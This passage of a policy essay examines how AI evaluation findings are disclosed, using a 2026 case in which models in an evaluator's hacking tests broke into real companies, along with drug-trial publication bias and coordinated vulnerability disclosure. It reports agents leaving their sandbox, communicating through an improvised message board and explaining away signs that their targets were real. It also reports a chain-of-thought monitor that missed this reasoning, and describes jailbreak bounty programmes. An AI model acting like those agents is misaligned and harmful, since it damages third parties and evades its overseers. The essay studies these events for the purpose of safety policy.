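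The break-ins were hard to notice because they were rare. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It adds that the model usually went astray late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security monitoring is little help because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity anyway.

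Rarity is a stronger reason to pool findings than the example of the hundred flaws. At a rate of one case in 23,500 runs, a developer with 10,000 test runs would have about a 35% chance of having even one in its records. Four developers with 10,000 runs each would have an 82% chance of having at least one between them, though someone would still have to look for it.

### What one disclosure set off

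On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face and called its findings preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

On 23 July, without waiting for the details, Anthropic began searching its own records for signs that Claude had also reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations. Irregular had told the other developers by the end of the month. Within about ten days, a short notice about one company's failure had led to the discovery of a different failure that affected four companies.

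This is the best evidence in the episode that sharing findings helps. OpenAI's announcement was useful because other developers learned from it that this kind of incident could happen and that they should look for it, even though OpenAI described neither Irregular's mistake nor a way to fix it. A company could share a similar warning about most incidents without giving away a trade secret or a working attack.

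Preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, also led Anthropic to find the fourth incident in August. Anthropic realised that its first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

### Could earlier sharing have prevented the repeats?

The best opportunity to prevent the break-ins from April onwards was in January. If Anthropic had noticed the incident then and told Irregular, its supplier, Irregular could have cut the internet connection in time. A private message would have been enough, so Anthropic wouldn't have needed to publish anything.

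Even so, a narrow fix might have failed. Irregular traces the shared problem to one test scenario, in which the name it invented for a fictional company turned out to match a real website. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so changing one name would have left the others exposed unless Irregular had also checked internet access in all its tests.

OpenAI had its own warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents could exchange information, and saw agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July,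 but says the people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They let the tests resume, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within days.

Earlier sharing could quite plausibly have prevented this break-in, but the information needed to pass between colleagues at one company, which no testing NDA prevented. If OpenAI had also warned other developers at the end of May, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner. That would have been too late for the January incident and the earliest of the April ones, and probably for Google's. An earlier search would still have helped the organisations whose systems the models had entered. The two that Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't noticed anything, and one incident had exposed credentials and several hundred rows from a live database.

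Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, so the seven weeks before Google confirmed its case probably led to no more break-ins of the same kind. Google had decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). If prevention were the only reason to disclose, Google's decision would be fairly easy to defend.

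### Did NDAs delay the announcements?

They may have, but there is no direct evidence. Meta's case became public through the press. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed it after a story in The Information, and CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular had told Google about its breaches roughly a week earlier. It later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments, "out of respect for their respective processes".

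An NDA could explain Irregular's behavior, but its contracts aren't public. The company may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing its customers, its lawyers may have worried about being sued, or it may not have finished investigating, which is the reason it gave at the time. Whatever the reason, Irregular was the only company with a view across all four developers, and it left it to each of them to tell the public.

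In its report, Irregular itself calls for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate, and for companies to agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts. Three of its staff also helped to write *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts on ways to improve AI security. Respondents ranked sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells security services, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from some of the recommendations, though information sharing is less obviously in its commercial interest than the recommended standards for red teaming.

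### What the public got wrong in the meantime

Until the common cause was clear, the announcements looked like unrelated escapes. The victims were also hard to count. Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked the same real website, so anyone who added up the victims in each company's statement could have counted one organisation two or three times. This is the overlap problem from capture–recapture, and in August only Irregular could have solved it.

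Constantin argues that the common cause, one badly configured test, makes the incident a problem of managing a supplier, whereas it would have been evidence of what AI can do if four companies had independently lost control of their models. Irregular similarly says the incident shows nothing particularly notable about any one model's behaviour.

Anthropic said something similar in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran the model from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. It also said it should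 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

For more than a month, outsiders had only Anthropic's interpretation, which the company later rejected, and little of the evidence they needed to question it. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, which a company that shared nothing would never have had to do. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could test its analysis.

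The September report contains at least one finding that other developers can use. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Any company with a similar monitor can now check whether it has the same weakness. If Anthropic had not shared this finding, other developers would have had to discover the problem themselves, perhaps after incidents of their own.

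The public still knows very little about how many other incidents there are. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and nothing else as serious. The first search found three incidents and the second found those three plus one more, so capture–recapture gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none are left. But the same company ran both searches and relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could easily have missed the same incidents. Weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

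The Irregular tests also produced unusually valuable evidence by accident. Models from several developers faced the same scenario with the same mistake in it, and some of them attacked a real company, though most runs stayed inside the simulation. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept going, while an internal research model eventually stopped, although it carried on in most of the re-runs. Comparing how often each developer's models attacked a real target, and what they did when they realised it was real, would tell researchers a good deal about whose training works better. To do this, researchers would need the transcripts from OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as Anthropic's, along with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

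## What happened when drug companies could withhold trial results?

Drug companies paid academics to test their products and, like AI developers, often had a contractual say over what those testers published. Doctors prescribed drugs based on what appeared in journals. Researchers eventually obtained a full set of trials for one type of drug and counted what had not been published.

### Betty Dong and Synthroid

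Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. By the 1980s it dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by a claim from its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, that competing versions were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to run a trial to prove it. Dong had recently published a letter favouring the brand-name versions, and both she and Flint expected the trial to support the claim.

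According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Dong's contract stated that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She assumed the clause was routine, but the university prohibited it. Sponsors were allowed at most 30 days to comment on a paper, and another 60 if they wanted to file a patent. Until 1993, however, the university had no general requirement for central review of such contracts.

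By the end of 1990 Dong had found that Synthroid and three competitors were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed them to the same extent and at the same rate, so patients could switch between them. She sent the data to Boots, which had taken over Flint. For the next four years Boots tried to discredit the study, alleging scores of flaws in its design, statistics and ethics. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems.

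Dong's team sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. After five reviewers read it, the journal accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. One university lawyer had told her earlier that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. By then Boots was negotiating the sale of its drug business, which increased the damages it might claim. The German company BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion.

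A few months later, employees of Boots published Dong's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion in their reanalysis and did not credit her team. For almost two years, the sponsor's account of the trial was the only one in print, and the contract prevented Dong's team from responding.

The Wall Street Journal exposed the affair in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company, now called Knoll, had misbranded Synthroid, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll stopped opposing publication later that month, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after the trial ended. Dong's team estimated that patients would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generic versions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997).

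Knoll's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk, and the company denied threatening to sue. Rennie concedes that the study wasn't perfect. The average level of an important hormone was similar on all four drugs, but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone changing brands. Doctors could have considered this reasonable objection in 1991 if both sides had been free to publish.

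The terms in Dong's case were common, although the case itself was extreme. Rennie cites a study of research centres that universities ran with industry, in which 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both. OpenAI's embedded assessors accepted a similar combination of terms in 2026, although OpenAI can only ask them to delay publication.

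### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, ran two trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored both. Its contract for one trial let it control the data for a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The contract for the other had no confidentiality clause.

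In 1996 Olivieri saw signs in the second trial that the drug was losing its effect. The hospital's ethics board agreed that she had to tell patients. Apotex disputed the risk, ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told anyone. The following year she found evidence that the drug might also scar the liver, and she told patients and regulators despite further warnings.

This account comes from a 2001 inquiry report for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which had earlier intervened in the dispute on Olivieri's side. A previous review set up by the hospital found that she had failed to report the liver risk to the ethics board. The inquiry concluded that she had no duty to, because the patients were no longer in a trial. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, by Thompson, Baird and Downie, discusses later decisions by three independent bodies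 and concludes that she was exonerated.

The science remained in dispute for longer. Olivieri's finding of liver damage came from 14 patients. In 2002 the journal CMAJ reported on a study of 112 liver biopsies that found no such damage. It also reported on a study in which deferiprone removed iron from the heart better than the standard drug did, but less well from the liver. The FDA refused to approve deferiprone as a first-choice treatment in 2009, then allowed it as a last resort in 2011. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie, 2019), which gives those dates, found the drug ineffective and toxic in most patients at one clinic.

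The inquiry argued that patients had a right to hear about the risk even if Olivieri turned out to be wrong, because she had reasonable grounds for believing in it. An AI evaluator with early evidence of a dangerous flaw may also be wrong, and the client may sincerely disagree. If the contract lets the client decide whether to share the evidence, the client can stop anyone else from examining it.

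### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured how often trial results go missing, which individual scandals can't show. It covered 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved. Companies had registered 74 trials of these drugs with the agency, involving 12,564 patients. Turner's team looked for each trial in the medical journals and compared any published result with the FDA's assessment.

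The FDA judged 38 trials favourable to the drug, and companies or their researchers published 37 of them. The other 36 trials were unfavourable or unclear. Of those, only three were published as unfavourable or unclear, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and 22 were not published at all.

Each recast trial had a main outcome, chosen in advance, on which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo. The published articles highlighted a better result instead. Two articles mentioned the main outcome less prominently, and nine left it out.

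A doctor who read all the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Publication also inflated the drugs' apparent benefit by about a third. Turner's team measured that benefit as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average.

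This is more extreme than the invented AI example, in which clients published 90% of favourable evaluations and 30% of unfavourable ones. For the antidepressants, 97% of favourable trials and 39% of the rest were published, and most of the papers reporting that 39% were misleading. Sponsors may not deserve all the blame, because Turner's team could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them.

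### How the missing trials came to light

The study was possible because the FDA had a list of the trials companies had registered with it. A company that wants to use a trial to get a drug approved must register the trial with the agency and submit a protocol for collecting and analysing the data. Afterwards, it must report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. Turner's team found the FDA's reviews of four drugs on its website and got reviews of the other eight from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom of information requests.

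The list was incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which also used FDA files, notes that the files omit trials run after a drug's approval. The files the FDA released for that study also lacked some figures for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat the placebo.

Still, the FDA's list made it possible to tell which trials were missing from the journals. If a study is on record before anyone knows its result, people can notice when the result never appears, even if the details are private. A journal reader who had known only that 74 trials existed would have seen that 23 were missing.

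But knowing that the trials existed would not have been enough to estimate the success rate. A reader who knew about all 74 trials would have counted 48 apparent successes. The success rate would then be 65% if all the missing trials had failed and 96% if all had succeeded. The true rate, 51%, is below that range because 11 of the apparent successes were not successes. To catch those, the reader would also have needed to know the main outcome chosen for each trial before its results came in.

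### Three remedies

The first remedy was for universities to refuse contracts that gave sponsors a veto over publication. Rennie thought all academic institutions should forbid such contracts, and recommended that national associations set common standards so that sponsors could not simply move to a more compliant university. Restrictions remained common, at least in Denmark. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* cites an earlier study of trials approved by Danish ethics committees, which found constraints on publication in 91% of protocols from 1994–95 and 93% of those from 2004. "Constraints" includes terms milder than a veto, but restrictions don't appear to have become less common.

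Medical journals had more leverage. In 2004 an international committee of their editors announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before it began. Companies want to publish their successful trials in good journals, but can't know in advance which trials will succeed, so they have to register all of them. The rate of registration rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

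The third step was a 2007 US act that made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices and required sponsors to post results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a trial must now be registered within 21 days after the first patient enrols, and a summary of its results must be posted within 12 months after its primary completion date. A company can no longer lawfully hide a failed trial covered by the act just by not writing a paper about it.

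### Do companies comply?

Compliance can be fairly good where the law requires trial results to be posted. In 2024, *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one group of diabetes drugs. Results had been posted for 110 of the 124 completed trials covered by the requirement (88%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (about a quarter), where posting was voluntary. These figures cover a single class of drug, so the rate for all trials could be quite different.

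The US government's register listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* says the act does not cover most of them. For example, observational studies and the earliest drug trials are exempt.

Researchers can also get round the rules. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research that found 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after they finished, and that some researchers avoided disclosure by leaving completed trials marked "ongoing". Some institutions were also poorly prepared. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey published in 2018 found that only 43% of US academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35% had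 one on reporting results.

Enforcement has been weak. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reported that the US government had not collected more than $5 billion in potential fines. Many journals that endorsed the editors' rule also continued to publish trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

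### Did the bias fall?

The 2022 study repeated the original comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable trials published as favourable | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials published as favourable | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials not published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
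| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies were much more likely than before to publish unfavourable trials accurately, and the exaggeration in effect size had halved. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner's team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Companies published every trial of the two newest drugs accurately, but for a third drug, vilazodone, they published two favourable trials and left out five unfavourable ones.

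Of the 15 unfavourable trials in the study's list, eight have a number in a public register. Six of those eight were published accurately, and the other two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look favourable. Of the seven without a number, only one was published. This is what one would expect if registration works, but 15 trials are very few, and companies probably ran many of the unregistered ones before registration became normal.

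Besides registration rules, Turner and colleagues mention lawsuits and growing awareness of the problem, and think that antidepressant reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules. Registration also can't stop authors from describing accurately reported results too favourably. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found 15 unfavourable antidepressant trials that authors had published without changing the outcome. Five of them still had a summary concluding that the treatment was effective.

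### What would a register of AI evaluations record?

METR's public list contains reports on fifteen evaluations, so readers can't tell whether a developer ever blocked another report. A register would list evaluations when they began.

Suppose an evaluator agrees in March to test whether a new model helps novices plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Before the first session, it registers its own name, the developer, the model version, the number of participants and the date by which it expects to report. It also registers its main measure, which compares the share of novices who produce a workable plan with the model's help to the share who do so using only a search engine, and states whether the developer can block the report or remove parts of it. None of these details would help an attacker. If the model goes on sale in June and no report has appeared by September, anyone can ask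 the evaluator and the developer why.

Choosing a main measure in advance would have helped when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR got very different estimates of the model's ability depending on whether it counted cheating as failure or success. It published both, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have picked one after seeing the results. Evaluators won't always foresee this kind of problem, so a register would have to accept changes to the plan and show the date of each one.

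Medicine also offers an idea for the approval clause. More than 300 journals accept or encourage Registered Reports, in which editors review a study's question and methods and make a preliminary decision to publish before data are collected. An AI developer could likewise consent to publication when the evaluation is registered, before it knows whether the result is embarrassing, and keep only a right to redact.

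Results would need to be due in less than a year, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The existence of an unreleased model can be a secret, so whoever ran the register might have to keep some entries sealed until the model's release. Entries for models that a company uses only internally would need a fixed opening date, or they might stay sealed forever.

### What a register would miss

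Much AI safety testing has no specific outcome that testers could name in advance. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring software was looking for any way to get past it. A register could record that one person spent three weeks on that software and what access they had, so readers would notice if no report followed. But if the report described one vulnerability, readers couldn't tell whether the researcher had found one or five, because nobody could have listed the vulnerabilities beforehand.

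A registry can also miss unplanned events. The public would have learned from an entry for one of Irregular's hacking tests that the test took place, but not that a model had broken into a real company during it. Medicine uses other channels to report unexpected harm, such as injuries from medical devices.

A register would also work less well for developers' own AI tests, because they are easier to run than drug trials. A drug trial needs patients and an ethics committee, so a company can't easily run one in secret, see the result, and then register it as new. A developer can run an AI test privately in an afternoon, adjust the questions until its model does well, and register that version. It may also run thousands of small tests a week, and registering each one would bury the important ones. A register would work better for evaluations by outsiders, which start with a signed agreement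 and a date, though a developer could still try out a test on its own model before inviting anyone in.

Drug companies register their trials largely because the FDA and the journals can refuse them something they want. Most AI developers don't need a journal to sell a model, and they can announce its test scores on their own websites. Outside evaluators could refuse to do unregistered work, but a developer could then look for a less scrupulous evaluator, as Rennie feared drug companies would go to more compliant universities.

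## Can coordinated disclosure handle AI flaws?

A register suits planned tests, but many software flaws are found outside them, often by people with no connection to the company that made the product. Software security handles these flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after an agreed or fixed period.

### From private report to publication

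Suppose a researcher discovers that a hospital's booking software lets anyone read patients' records. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, and explains how to reproduce it. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw, write a patch and send it to hospitals. The vendor or a coordinator also gives the flaw a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Then the researcher or the vendor publishes the details.

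If the vendor doesn't reply, or several vendors have the same flaw, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards the report to the affected vendors and publishes the flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It announced the same period in 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix needs a hard change, such as a new technical standard. If a vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

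Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows more time. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the flaw 30 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can finish within a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

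Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). For instance, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list is similar to the register of AI evaluations described earlier, but it contains flaws that somebody has already found.

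### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

A vendor pays for the engineers who write a patch, but its customers suffer most of the harm from a break-in. As long as few people know about the flaw, the vendor loses little by putting off the work. A deadline makes delay riskier, because a vendor that misses it has to explain to customers why it left them exposed after 90 days' warning. The deadline also gives the finder less reason to publish at once. CERT/CC argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force vendors to act.

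There is some evidence that coordinated disclosure works for software flaws. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that vendors released patches faster once a flaw was public. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero said in about January 2020 that vendors had met its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported. That figure has no comparison group, and some of those vendors would have fixed the flaws within 90 days without a deadline.

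Smaller projects are often much slower. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for 686 Python packages. Developers dealt with about 41% of the flaws only after they had become public, with a median delay of two months. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found that website owners took more than seven months on average to fix flaws reported through an open bounty platform.

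A vendor with no engineers to fix a flaw can't meet a disclosure deadline. Deadlines probably work best on vendors with a security team, paying customers and a reputation to lose, and the largest AI developers have all three.

### Who is free to publish?

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company only if the finder is free to publish when it passes. Project Zero doesn't need Apple's permission to look for flaws in macOS or to publish them. A penetration tester, who is paid by a company to break into its systems, usually signs an NDA and gives the report to the client. If the client ignores the report, a tester bound by an NDA can't set a deadline and then publish.

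In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Some programmes let the finder publish after the fix, but others, especially private ones that admit only invited researchers, forbid it. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* treats a bounty partly as a way for a vendor to obtain reports that finders might otherwise have made public. If the terms include an NDA, the vendor is also paying the finder to keep the flaw confidential.

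A researcher who signs an NDA before starting work gives up the right to publish without knowing what they will find. If the company then rejects the submission, the researcher may go unpaid and still be barred from telling anyone. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out programmes that prohibit public disclosure, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of an NDA before reporting.

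OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI developers that offer a route for reporting jailbreaks, both attach an NDA to their bounty programs covering biological and other mass-casualty weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the terms. OpenAI's NDA covers all findings, as described earlier. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

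Yet when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out. It runs a separate programme for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with hacking. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

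| Channel | When the finding can become public |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with exceptions |
| Google Project Zero | 30 days after a patch, or on day 90 without one |
| VulnCheck | After 120 days, or when the vendor publishes a patch |
| Anthropic's hacking jailbreak programme | At a time coordinated with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent |
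| OpenAI's biology bounty | The NDA covers all findings, with no end date in the published rule |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its hacking abilities, so Anthropic badly needed a credible way to receive reports. There may also be a safety reason, since defenders can patch software against a new attack more easily than they can protect people against a new pathogen. But that doesn't explain why researchers can't even mention the existence of a jailbreak that has since been fixed.

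The hacking programme doesn't pay. A researcher who needs the income may therefore still choose a bounty with an NDA.

### What a safe harbour protects

A researcher who signs no confidentiality agreement can still face penalties, because most AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards. In software security, companies commonly offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith and follow their rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Companies could suspend a researcher's account, which is a serious problem when a model can only be studied through an account.

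Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, compared with 18% of the others. But only 48 vendors mentioned them, and 96 had no public reporting channel. A safe harbour may cover only the flaws that the company invites people to report, and many companies exclude jailbreaks.

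A safe harbour also does not cancel an NDA. It can protect someone from being sued for probing a model, but a bounty participant who has signed away the right to publish could still be sued for breach of contract if they publish. An outside finder who wants to set a disclosure deadline therefore needs both permission to test and the right to publish.

### A shared reporting system for AI

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposed adapting software disclosure to AI. According to the paper, people who found a flaw at the time tended to email a single company, post it on social media before somebody else did, or keep quiet because they didn't know whom to tell.

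*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposal. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and states which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the report would also include how often the bad output appears. Developers would accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws, allow anonymous reports, and promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every company that could help fix the flaw and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

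The centre matters because flaws often transfer from one model to another. A jailbreak might affect two versions of Meta's Llama, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and products that other companies have built on them. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues found that a single hidden change to a text's encoding could disrupt several companies' language models. Boucher's team reported the flaw but got little response, and most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

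It is much less clear how often flaws transfer between systems. Longpre and Appel write that the same flaw is "often" present in similar systems, but their summary gives no rate. The word "universal" can also mislead, because a jailbreak that is universal in the bounty sense may still fail on every other company's model. Somebody has to test the other models to find out, and an NDA with the first company may not allow the finder to share the prompt with anyone who could run those tests.

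### What exists so far

On 1 July 2026, some of the same researchers released a working version of the reporting form. They had first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels for ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are separate from their weapons bounties. But there was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same flaw.

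Suppose a researcher with no contract finds the invented spreadsheet trick in four companies' models. In FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The researcher then fills in at least six fields and names the affected models. The tool produces a single machine-readable report and a list of suggested recipients. The researcher can also download the report and send it without leaving a copy on the tool's server.

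A tool that sends one flaw report to many organisations could save a lot of work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The tool it presents is still a demonstration and delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, so a company on its list of suggested recipients may not get the report.

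FLARE-AI's most important connection is to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go from FLARE-AI into the system that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC staff can then contact the affected companies, issue CVE identifiers and publish a notice. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and his co-authors wanted may therefore not require a new organisation. However, CERT/CC can decline cases, and it has far more experience with software bugs than with models that give dangerous biology advice.

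Later proposals add details. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta would automatically receive every report marked "Llama 3.3". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify all the affected developers at once and pay finders from a fund shared by the developers.

Some companies have failed at the first step of coordinated disclosure, which is reading the reports they receive. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

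### When is an AI flaw fixed?

A software patch often removes a bug completely, but retraining a model or adding a filter may only lower its failure rate. Suppose the spreadsheet trick worked in 31 of 40 attempts before an update and in none of 40 afterwards. The true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have a roughly even chance of getting an answer.

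A deadline for fixing an AI flaw needs a definition of "fixed" that both sides accept at the start, such as the flaw reappearing no more than once in 1,000 attempts with 20 reworded versions of the prompt. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) similarly argue that a reported machine learning flaw has to meet a threshold of statistical validity before it counts. One alarming transcript doesn't show how often the model does the same thing.

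Many vendors avoid the problem by not inviting reports of jailbreaks or hallucinations (made-up facts). Piao and colleagues examined vendors' policies and found that nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which someone steals a model's workings, invited reports of it. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations. OpenAI said it excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing them all might be "completely infeasible".

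Google's first reason makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but less so when the answer helps that user attack somebody else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take years, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A developer that can't fix the underlying weakness can often block the reported version.

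AI companies that run models on their own servers have an advantage over software vendors whose customers must install patches, because every customer gets a new filter at the same time. Project Zero's extra 30 days for installing patches would mostly be unnecessary. But outsiders may not be able to tell what changed. A company can update a hosted model without changing the model's name, and the person who found the flaw may then be unable to reproduce the original failure.

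### Open models and shared flaws

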